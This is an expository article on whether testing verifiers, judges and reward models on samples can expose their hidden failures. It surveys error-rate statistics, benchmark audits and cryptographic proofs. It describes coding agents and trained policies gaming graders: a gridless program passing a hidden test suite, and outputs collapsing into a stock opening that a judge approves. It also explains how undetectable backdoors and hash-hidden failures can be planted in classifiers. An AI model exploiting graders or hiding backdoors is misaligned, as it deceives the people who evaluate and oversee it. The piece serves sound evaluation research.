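# Can testing on samples reveal the hidden failures of AI verifiers, graders and reward models?

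## What verifiers are and how their failures can stay hidden

A verifier is any program or model that accepts, rejects or scores the output of an AI system. Developers use verifiers to measure models, filter training data, choose among candidate answers and supply the reward in training. Evaluators usually test a verifier by drawing a sample of inputs, comparing its verdicts with the correct ones and counting the errors. A verifier can make no errors on the sample and still fail on inputs outside it.

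In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built and then audited ReviveBench, a benchmark for coding agents (language models that write and run software over many steps). Ten of its tasks involve repairing software that no longer runs, and another thirteen involve building an engineering program from a written specification. Agents are graded by test suites they never see. One of the thirteen tasks calls for a fluid-dynamics solver, which would normally divide space into a grid and compute the flow across it. During the audit, Liu and colleagues found a 134-line program that had no grid and instead evaluated solution formulas printed in the specification. It also wrote zero for the divergence, a diagnostic that should stay near zero if the simulated fluid neither appears nor vanishes, instead of computing it. They copied the program, renamed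 one output key and left the numerical logic unchanged, and the copy passed every check in the hidden test suite.

The suite took the divergence from the program's own report, when it should have recomputed the figure from the program's results. Graders for a circuit-layout task in the same benchmark did recompute the reported wire length, so Liu and colleagues knew of the safeguard and had left it out here. The three strongest models had written real solvers, of 477 to 1,560 lines, but their full marks were no evidence of this because a program without a solver could earn the same marks. Liu and colleagues withdrew a claim that had rested on those marks. Running a good reference solution through the suite would not have exposed the fault, because it shows only that one good program passes.

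### Kinds of verifier and their uses

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. For a language model, the context is usually a question or a programming task, and the candidate is the model's output. The model that produces the output is called the policy. Most verifiers for language models are answer checkers, executed tests, judges or reward models.

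An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference. It may match strings, allow a numerical tolerance or test whether two expressions are algebraically equal. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

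Verifiers that use executed tests run a generated program and accept it if it passes every test case. These tests can reject good solutions and accept bad ones, sometimes on the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, which found that the tests rejected working solutions in at least 59.4% of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would refuse roughly half of the code changes that had passed the tests. According to The Decoder, many of the refusals were for functional faults rather than style. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

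A judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to grade outputs. Judges can grade open-ended work that no test suite covers, but they tend to accept too much. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge and a strict rule-based checker graded the same 997 responses to mathematics problems. The judge accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected one that the checker accepted. Part of that gap came from the checker's strictness. A blind review of the disagreements estimated that the judge wrongly accepted about 4.0% of responses. Smaller judges also tend to accept too much. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they had accepted.

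A reward model gives each output a numerical score. Developers usually train it by having people choose the better of two outputs, and the model learns to score the preferred one higher. Not all learned verifiers are lenient. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in a calibration set and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

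Researchers often use one verifier for several purposes. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) proposes small sets of Python checks for evaluation, reranking candidates, repair and training rewards. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching, a symbolic mathematics checker, a judge and code execution both to compute rewards and to score the finished model. If a policy learns to exploit a verifier's mistake in training, the same mistake will also raise its evaluation score. For some of its evaluations, the selective prediction study added two judges from other model families to rule out the systematic errors of a single judge.

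### Ground truth and error rates

A verdict is wrong when it differs from the ground truth, which is the verdict the designer intends. Ground truth therefore depends on what the designer wants. A lucky guess on a mathematics task counts as correct if the designer wants a correct final answer, but wrong if the designer wants valid reasoning. The 134-line program printed acceptable numbers, and it is a failure only because the designer meant the task to require a solver. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on training coding agents at the Chinese developer Alibaba, argues that every verifier is a proxy for human intent, which people often cannot state in full until they see a counterexample.

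Once ground truth is settled, a verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it can hide a high rate of one of them.

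Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured this using feedback that language models wrote on faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then acted as judges. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. The table shows what a judge with exactly those rates would do with 1,000 items.

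| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Invalid feedback | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The judge's accuracy is 90.7% (907 out of 1,000), lower than the 92.5% a program would score by accepting everything. The judge's false positive rate is about 75% (56 out of 75).

The judge's failures stay hidden only when wrong outputs are scarce. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades 500 valid and 500 invalid items, it accepts 480 of the valid ones and 375 of the invalid ones. Its accuracy drops to 60.5%, and it marks 85.5% of the feedback as valid when the true figure is 50%. If a share θ of outputs is correct, the expected share that a judge accepts is θ(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − θ)(false positive rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a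 false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, which overestimates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates any model above that.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected. For the judge in the table, it is 60.5% whatever the mix of correct and wrong outputs. A judge with the two shares swapped would also score 60.5%, though it would reject three-quarters of the valid feedback. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends the measure, therefore recommends checking the underlying table of counts as well.

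### Three properties of a failure set

An error rate summarises how often a verifier is wrong over some collection of inputs. An input here means the task together with the output being judged. The failure set is the set of all inputs on which the verdict is wrong, whether or not anyone has tried them. The test distribution is the probability distribution from which an evaluator draws test inputs, and ε is the probability that one draw lands in the failure set. For the judge in the table, ε is 9.3%, which counts both the 37 wrong rejections and the 56 wrong acceptances.

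Discussions of verifier reliability often conflate three properties that a failure set, or part of one, may have. It may be rare under the test distribution, meaning that ε is small. It may be hard to find by search, in which an evaluator chooses inputs deliberately. How hard depends on the evaluator's budget and access. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box testing also uses the verifier's code or weights. The set may also be reachable by the policy in use, meaning that this model produces outputs in the set, now or after further training. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

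A failure can be rare among ordinary answers but easy to find by deliberate search, and policies can still reach it in training. For example, some judges approve a response that consists only of a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". A sample of ordinary answers will contain almost no such responses, but anyone who tries a few dozen degenerate ones is likely to find the failure. In one training run in the survey, 94.26% of the outputs turned into that opening. A random sample with no failures would have correctly shown that the failure was rare among ordinary answers, but it would not have warned of this outcome. An afternoon of deliberate search might have prevented it.

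Finding a failure in a verifier does not show that a policy trained against it will exploit that failure. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges and trained policies against those judges. The policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

A failure is more worrying when the evaluator's search misses it but the policy reaches it. The survey gives the example of a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. The model had resisted gradient attacks, a white-box search that uses the model's derivatives to push an input towards a higher score, but a policy trained against the model still exploited it. Training is also a search, and evidently a feasible one, so the failure was hidden only from the method the evaluators had tried.

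A common failure is not always harmful. The original tests of MBPP, a set of small Python exercises, accept 15.30% of one base model's programs that a larger test suite rejects, although inspection showed that only about half of those are wrong. Any modest sample would reveal a problem of that size. Training against the original tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

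None of these cases is a hidden failure set in the strict sense. Such a set must have negligible probability under the test distribution, and no feasible search by the evaluator can find a member of it. No catalogue of known bugs could supply an example, because somebody found every bug in it, so the case for such sets has to come from theory. If they exist, ordinary training should not find them either, unless the policy has more computing power than the evaluator or has information the evaluator lacks.

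### Why a verifier in use meets different inputs

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than every correct answer. A test on a few hundred outputs will probably miss it. With n = 1,000, however, about 9.5% of batches contain at least one such output (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and best-of-n selects one whenever it is present. The error therefore affects nearly one in ten delivered answers, even though the policy still produces it only once in 10,000 outputs.

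Reinforcement learning changes the policy as well. In a common version, the policy writes several responses to each problem and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with a positive result more likely in future. Suppose seven of eight responses to a hard problem fail and the verifier wrongly accepts the eighth. The average is 1/8, so the accepted response gets a value of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The false positive is then the only response that training reinforces. Over many rounds, the policy can drift towards outputs that were rare when the evaluator ran the test. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports collapses in performance even when the initial false positive rate was very low.

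Even without selection or training, a verifier can miss more errors when a better policy writes the solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of solutions without giving them a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument, whereas weak ones often contradict themselves. Any correction that treats a judge's error rates as fixed can therefore be wrong when the policy changes. Jain and colleagues use such a correction and acknowledge that it rests on a strong assumption. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how many exploitable false positives a policy will produce, though they note that nobody has yet measured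 this directly during reinforcement learning.

Suppose an evaluator draws a large sample, compares every verdict with ground truth and finds no errors. If the draws were independent, this result puts an upper limit on ε, and a larger sample lowers the limit. The result does not directly show what errors a determined search would find, or what the policy will write once selection or training has favoured high scores.

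## What a random sample can establish

Suppose a verifier's failure set has probability ε under the test distribution. Then m independent random draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. To find at least one failure with confidence 1 − η, an evaluator needs (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ η, which takes about ln(1/η)/ε draws when ε is small. For 95% confidence, that is about 3/ε draws. For ε = 0.001, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that the first failure turns up after 1,000 draws on average, but that the evaluator needs 2,996 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

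The same formula gives an upper limit on ε when a sample contains no failures. After m failure-free draws, the evaluator can reject every value of ε that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 draws contain no failures, ε is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials as enough for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many draws, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Each draw also needs a correct verdict to compare with the verifier's, and an expert who spent a minute on each of the three million would need 50,000 hours.

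The 95% means that a verifier with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. It does not mean that 95% of verifiers with clean samples have failure rates below the limit, because that also depends on how common bad verifiers are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates the chance of a clean result for safety tests of language models, and the arithmetic is the same for verifiers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

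| True failure rate | 520 samples | 2,100 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 items is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur draws both conclusions and argues against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

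A limit on the overall error rate, ε, covers both false positives and false negatives, and it can be much tighter than the limit on false positives alone. At the rate Jain and colleagues found, only about 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback on student programs would be wrong. If a judge assessed all 1,000 correctly, its overall error rate would be below 0.3%, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 3.9%, because only the 75 wrong pieces could have produced a false positive.

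The formula also assumes independent draws. Test writers often produce a family of items from one template, and a verifier that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 1,000 items in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the test carries about as much information as 294 independent items, and the limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Kaur also counts a hundred probes as a single trial if an expert writes each one in light of the last.

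### Errors in the ground-truth labels

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the correct verdict on every input. In practice, the evaluator has a label from a person or another model, and that label may be wrong. Let a be the share of correct verdicts that the labels wrongly mark as failures, and d the share of real failures that they correctly mark as failures. If the true failure rate is ε, the measured rate is a(1 − ε) + dε, or a + (d − a)ε. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to certify language models with an imperfect judge, and it also applies to certifying a verifier with imperfect labels.

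When failures are rare, false alarms can make up much of the measured failure rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels sampled content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, the measured rate is 0.19%, and about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

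An evaluator who knew a and d exactly could undo the distortion by computing ε = (measured rate − a)/(d − a). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. But the evaluator has to estimate a and d from a smaller set of carefully checked cases, and the uncertainty in those estimates does not shrink as the main sample grows. Suppose the labels reveal 90% of real failures and raise false alarms on 1% of correct verdicts, and the evaluator estimates the false alarm rate from 1,000 checked cases. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Feng and colleagues propose a test that allows for such uncertainty. Under their test, the expected upper limit on the failure rate would not be much below 0.6% even for a verifier that never fails, no matter how many imperfectly labelled cases the evaluator adds. In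 their comparisons, every practical method performed worse than a hypothetical test that used the judge's exact error rates. To establish a limit of one in a million, the evaluator would have to know the false alarm rate to about that precision, which would again take millions of checked cases.

Labels that miss failures cause the opposite error. If they reveal only half of the real failures and raise no false alarms, 1,000 clean samples limit ε to 0.6% rather than 0.3%. If they reveal none, a clean sample sets no limit. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found nearly that situation in a company's food-ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Taken at face value, the clean result would have put the rate of faulty conversations below about 3%. The check responded only to crashes,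 missing replies and a few hard-coded conditions. A judge in the same system recorded suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the developers had never connected its notes to the check.

Public benchmarks for verifiers have enough bad labels to limit what a random sample can establish. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of them for judges and reward models. They flagged items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. In one flagged item, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labelled as better claimed that women are expected to lead meetings. The method flagged about 5% of the items it could analyse, and 32% in the hard chat subset of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. GPT-5.4, drawing on the opinions of several strong models, rated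 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others as mislabelled or open to dispute. Those figures imply doubtful labels on roughly 6–7% of items. A perfect verifier would therefore appear to fail on several per cent of items, and an evaluator who trusted the labels could not certify that its failure rate was even as low as 1%.

Experts can re-examine every case where the verifier and the label disagree, which removes most false alarms with modest effort. This review misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, a particular risk when a model similar to the verifier wrote the labels. A larger sample does not average out such errors. Mahran (2026) points out in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a grader which cannot tell two cases apart must misjudge one of them if their correct verdicts differ.

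### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

Even with perfect labels, a clean sample supports conclusions only about the test distribution. Srivastava asks how badly an evaluator can misjudge risk when the inputs in deployment come from a different distribution. In one example, a developer tests a self-driving car on data with very little snow, but the customer lives somewhere snowy.

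The proof uses the two-point method, a standard technique that compares two systems an evaluator cannot easily tell apart. Here, one verifier never fails, and the other fails on a set of inputs that has probability ε in testing and δ in use. The two give the same verdicts on all other inputs. Each failure causes an extra loss L, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the verifiers' risk in use (the expected loss per input) differs by δL. The evaluator draws m test inputs, observes the verdicts and estimates the risk.

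With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, every draw misses the failure set. The data then look the same whichever verifier is under test, so the evaluator can only guess. If the two verifiers are equally likely, the evaluator picks the wrong one with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying these two lower bounds gives Srivastava's bound for passive evaluators, who sample at random. For at least one of the two verifiers, the average error of the estimate is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

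Suppose the failure set has a probability of one in 10,000 in testing and 20% in use, each failure causes the maximum loss of 1, and the evaluator draws 1,000 inputs. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The true risk is either 0 or 20%, and the estimate is off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. The bound is conservative, because even the evaluator's safest policy, which is to answer 9.5% after every clean sample, gives an average error of 9.5 points for either verifier. With 30,000 draws, (1 − ε)ᵐ drops to about 0.05 and the bound to 0.25 points.

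The error is large here because the argument allows δ to be 2,000 times ε. Srivastava's theorem doesn't show how often such a gap occurs. Training can produce one, as it did in the run whose outputs collapsed into a stock opening.

### Choosing the queries

An evaluator can also choose each input in light of earlier verdicts, from inside or outside the test distribution. Srivastava proves that this does not help when the failure set's location is random. In the proof, a random function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier fails exactly when the number is below ε. The numbers of any m inputs are independent of one another, so earlier verdicts give no information about untested inputs, and each new query hits the failure set with probability ε, however the evaluator chose it. The chance of at least one hit in m queries is therefore at most mε.

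If no query hits the fault, the evaluator again cannot tell the faulty verifier from a perfect one. The two-point argument then gives a worst-case average error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). For ε = 1/10,000, L = 1 and m = 1,000 queries, this lower bound is 0.0000225, or about 0.002 percentage points.

That error is tiny, and Srivastava explains why the construction cannot produce a larger one. When the failures are placed at random, their expected probability is ε under every input distribution, including the one in use. Random placement hides the failures from even a clever evaluator, but it cannot also make them much more common in use than in testing. They can be much more common in use only if whoever supplies the inputs there has information that the evaluator lacks, and Srivastava constructs such a case from a cryptographic secret.

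A policy without privileged information is as likely as the evaluator to find a failure on each attempt, but it may make far more attempts. If one output in 10,000 triggers a failure, an evaluator's 1,000 queries will find 0.1 failures on average, while a training run that calls the verifier on a million different outputs will find about 100.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models contain such sets. The verifier failures found so far tend to follow patterns. An evaluator who learns that a judge accepts a lone colon would try other near-empty responses next. Adaptive search has an advantage against such failures, and the random construction is designed to remove that advantage.

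### Several environments, and claims about every input

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Random sampling is enough for a claim about average performance under one known distribution, with no assumptions about the system being tested. Claims about several distributions or about every input are harder to support.

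A verifier may have to work in several environments, such as different subjects or the outputs of different policies. Suppose there are k environments and the evaluator wants to estimate the error rate in each to within a tolerance t. If the environments have no inputs in common, results from one provide no information about another, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k/t².

Overlap between environments reduces the number of samples the evaluator needs. The evaluator can draw all the samples from one distribution, q, and weight each result by p/q, where p is the input's probability in the environment of interest. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but large weights make it noisy. Wu and colleagues measure the noise with the χ² divergence, which is the average of (p/q − 1)² over draws from q. They choose q to minimize the largest divergence among the environments,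 and call the minimum the χ²-radius, V. The evaluator then needs a number of samples proportional to (1 + V) log(k/η)/t², where η is the permitted chance of error.

For example, suppose each environment is uniform over a different half of a pool of inputs, and q is uniform over the whole pool. Every weight is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of k instead of with k. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this logarithmic growth in general. They also prove that the number of samples must grow with V, but only for methods whose weights are not too extreme.

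Their guarantee assumes that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution in advance, but nobody knows the output distribution of a policy that hasn't been trained yet. Once the new policy exists, an evaluator could in principle reweight the old sample, because language models assign a computable probability to each output. However, the divergence between the two policies compounds with output length. If the new policy's χ² divergence from the old one is only 0.1 at each token (a word or part of a word), it is about 13,800 over 100 tokens. Collecting and labeling a new sample would usually be easier.

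A designer may need more than a good average, such as a verifier that is right on every input or makes at most a fixed number of errors. Wu and colleagues study this requirement for Boolean circuits, which are programs made of logic gates. Each circuit takes n bits and returns one bit, with 1 marking a failure. The evaluator must estimate how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs fail, to within M. Wu and colleagues compare a circuit that never fails with one that fails on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The faulty circuit can be small because it only has to check whether its input, read as a number, lies between two constants. With T queries, the chance of hitting the run is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ. If that chance is a quarter or less, the evaluator will usually see only zeros even from the faulty circuit, and any estimate based on them is off by more than M for one of the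 two circuits.

For 64-bit inputs, this means a billion queries cannot reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with 4.6 billion failures. Two 64-bit numbers are enough to describe the faulty circuit, so black-box testing can miss the failures of even a very simple program. The theorem is consistent with the zero-failure bound. The faulty circuit fails on about one in four billion inputs, and a billion random samples without a failure only support an upper limit of about three in a billion on the failure rate.

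This problem does not arise for some restricted classes of program. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one cannot have a small failure set. If the evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, a wrong program has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Nobody has a comparable guarantee about how the failures of judges and reward models are distributed.

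### Expected loss and costly failures

Defenders of random sampling can reply that it still establishes a limit on expected loss. If inputs in use follow the test distribution and the labels are right, 1,000 random samples with no failures show, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss per use is at most 0.3% of the loss from one failure. This holds for any verifier, including one with a randomly located failure set or a faulty circuit of the kind that Wu and colleagues describe. If δ equals ε, Srivastava's passive bound is at most εL/4, which is not alarming. Users of a judge that measures average quality over many ordinary answers often need only a limit on expected loss.

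The reply depends on the test distribution matching the distribution in use. Kaur notes that without a known link between the two, a test that finds no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, which the sample of ordinary user queries did not represent. For verifiers, best-of-n selection makes the two distributions differ even when the policy stays the same.

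Even with a perfect match, a low expected loss per use can make at least one failure nearly certain over many uses. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million uses produce about 3,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of no failure in N uses, ε must be no higher than about 0.05/N, and certifying that requires a sample of about 58N with no failures. An organisation planning a million uses of a verifier would first need about 58 million correctly labelled tests.

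The required sample also grows with the severity of a failure. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator starts with even odds that the failure rate is p or half of p. A test with no failures justifies release only if it moves the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. That takes 915 trials if p is 1%, and 92,097 if p is one in 10,000.

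Kaur's calculation assigns a finite loss to even the worst outcome. *R-BED* rejects this for prohibited or irreversible harms, which it treats as unacceptable however small their expected value. An evaluator who accepts that rule needs either a proof that the verifier cannot make the error that would lead to such a harm, or a separate safeguard that prevents the error from causing it.

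## When hidden failure sets exist

The faulty circuit that Wu and colleagues describe hides its failures from an evaluator who sees only its verdicts, but anyone who read its code would find the two constants that mark where it fails. To hide failures from someone who can read the code, a designer needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Cryptographic hash functions are the usual example. A hash function quickly turns an input of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. An input that produces a given string is a preimage of that string, and no published method finds preimages for the standard 256-bit hashes much faster than guessing. Each guess has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of success. A machine making a billion billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 in 10⁴² chance of finding a preimage.

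A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. Formally, a function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it but no polynomial-time program, given f(x) for a random x, can find an input that f maps to f(x), except with negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every k, it falls below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, encryption and digital signatures are impossible unless one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) notes that the best-known candidates rely on the difficulty of factoring, of computing discrete logarithms and of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

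### A failure hidden behind a hash

Suppose a designer has a checker that is right on every input for a simple task, such as adding two numbers, and each response may end with a free-text comment. A saboteur picks a random string r, computes y = f(r), and builds a verifier V that copies the checker but also accepts any response whose comment is a preimage of y. V's failure set consists of the wrong answers with such a comment.

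If an evaluator could find a member of this set with more than negligible probability, anyone could use that evaluator to invert f. Given y, they would build V, give it to the evaluator, and read the preimage off the comment in the bad input it returned. Since f is one-way, no such evaluator exists. This holds even if the evaluator reads V's code, because the code contains y but not r. It also holds for random sampling, which is one way of searching. The failures therefore have negligible probability under every test distribution that someone without r can efficiently sample.

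A simpler construction would defeat black-box testing. If V stored r itself and accepted any comment equal to r, an evaluator with T queries would find the failure with probability at most T/2ⁿ, whether or not one-way functions exist. But anyone who inspected V could read r, so the one-way function is necessary only because evaluators may inspect V.

These claims are about verifiers generated at random. If a fixed verifier has a failure, some short program prints it, so finding that failure is never hard in the formal sense. Producing that program from the verifier V is the hard part.

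### The equivalence with one-way functions

A generator is an efficient procedure that outputs a verifier V together with an input that V wrongly accepts. It is hiding if no efficient algorithm given only V can find a wrongly accepted input with more than negligible probability. If errors are efficiently recognisable, meaning that a polynomial-time procedure can decide whether a given verifier wrongly accepts a given input, then hiding generators exist exactly when one-way functions exist.

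The saboteur's method proves half of this. Given a one-way function f, the generator picks r, builds V from f(r), and outputs V with a wrong answer whose comment is r. Anyone can recognise an error by running both V and the correct checker and comparing the results.

For the other half, we start with a hiding generator, whose random choices we write as a string of coin tosses c. Let F(c) be the verifier that the generator outputs when its coin tosses are c, leaving out the input x. F is easy to compute by running the generator. If someone could invert F, then given V they could find coin tosses c′, perhaps different from the original ones, with F(c′) = V. Running the generator on c′ would produce V along with an input that V wrongly accepts. They would have found a failure from V alone, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is hiding, so F is one-way.

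Treating a sampling procedure as a function of its coin tosses is a standard technique, and *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* uses it for a related result. If an efficient sampler produces problems together with their solutions, and the problems are hard on average for everyone else to solve, then one-way functions exist. Livne (2009) describes this general fact as well known in *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness*. Here the problem is a verifier, and the solution is an input it wrongly accepts.

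A saboteur doesn't need to know which candidate function is secure. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* proves that one particular generator of solved problems is secure if any generator is, and Leonid Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. These universal constructions matter more in theory than in practice.

### If P equals NP

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, solutions that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently. An evaluator with V's code and a way of recognising errors could then find a wrongly accepted input of any reasonable length, or establish that none exists. Neither one-way functions nor hiding generators would exist. An evaluator who saw only V's verdicts would gain nothing, because they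 would still have to guess the password r from 2ⁿ possible strings.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems in NP have hard cases, but not that anyone can generate hard cases together with their solutions. In one intermediate possibility, called Pessiland, a procedure could generate verifiers whose failures are hard to find, but nobody could generate such a verifier while knowing one of its failures. Livne tried to convert samplers of hard problems into samplers that also produce the solutions, but proved that, under plausible assumptions and with a limit on the new sampler's randomness, no conversion works in every case.

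Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, and even a proof that P = NP might not give a method fast enough to use. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

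Individual candidate functions can be broken without settling the general question. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A saboteur's hidden failures would stay hidden unless they relied on a broken function.

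### Backdoors in trained classifiers

A verifier that accepts or rejects is a classifier, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide failures in a classifier. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The model does well on the bank's own test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to get approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

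In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One replaces the normal training procedure and outputs a classifier and a key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the classifier gives the opposite verdict. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm that can only query the classifier can distinguish it from a normally trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for algorithms that receive the classifier's full description, including its weights.

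They prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Someone without the key cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even with the backdoored classifier's code. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which roughly means that seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

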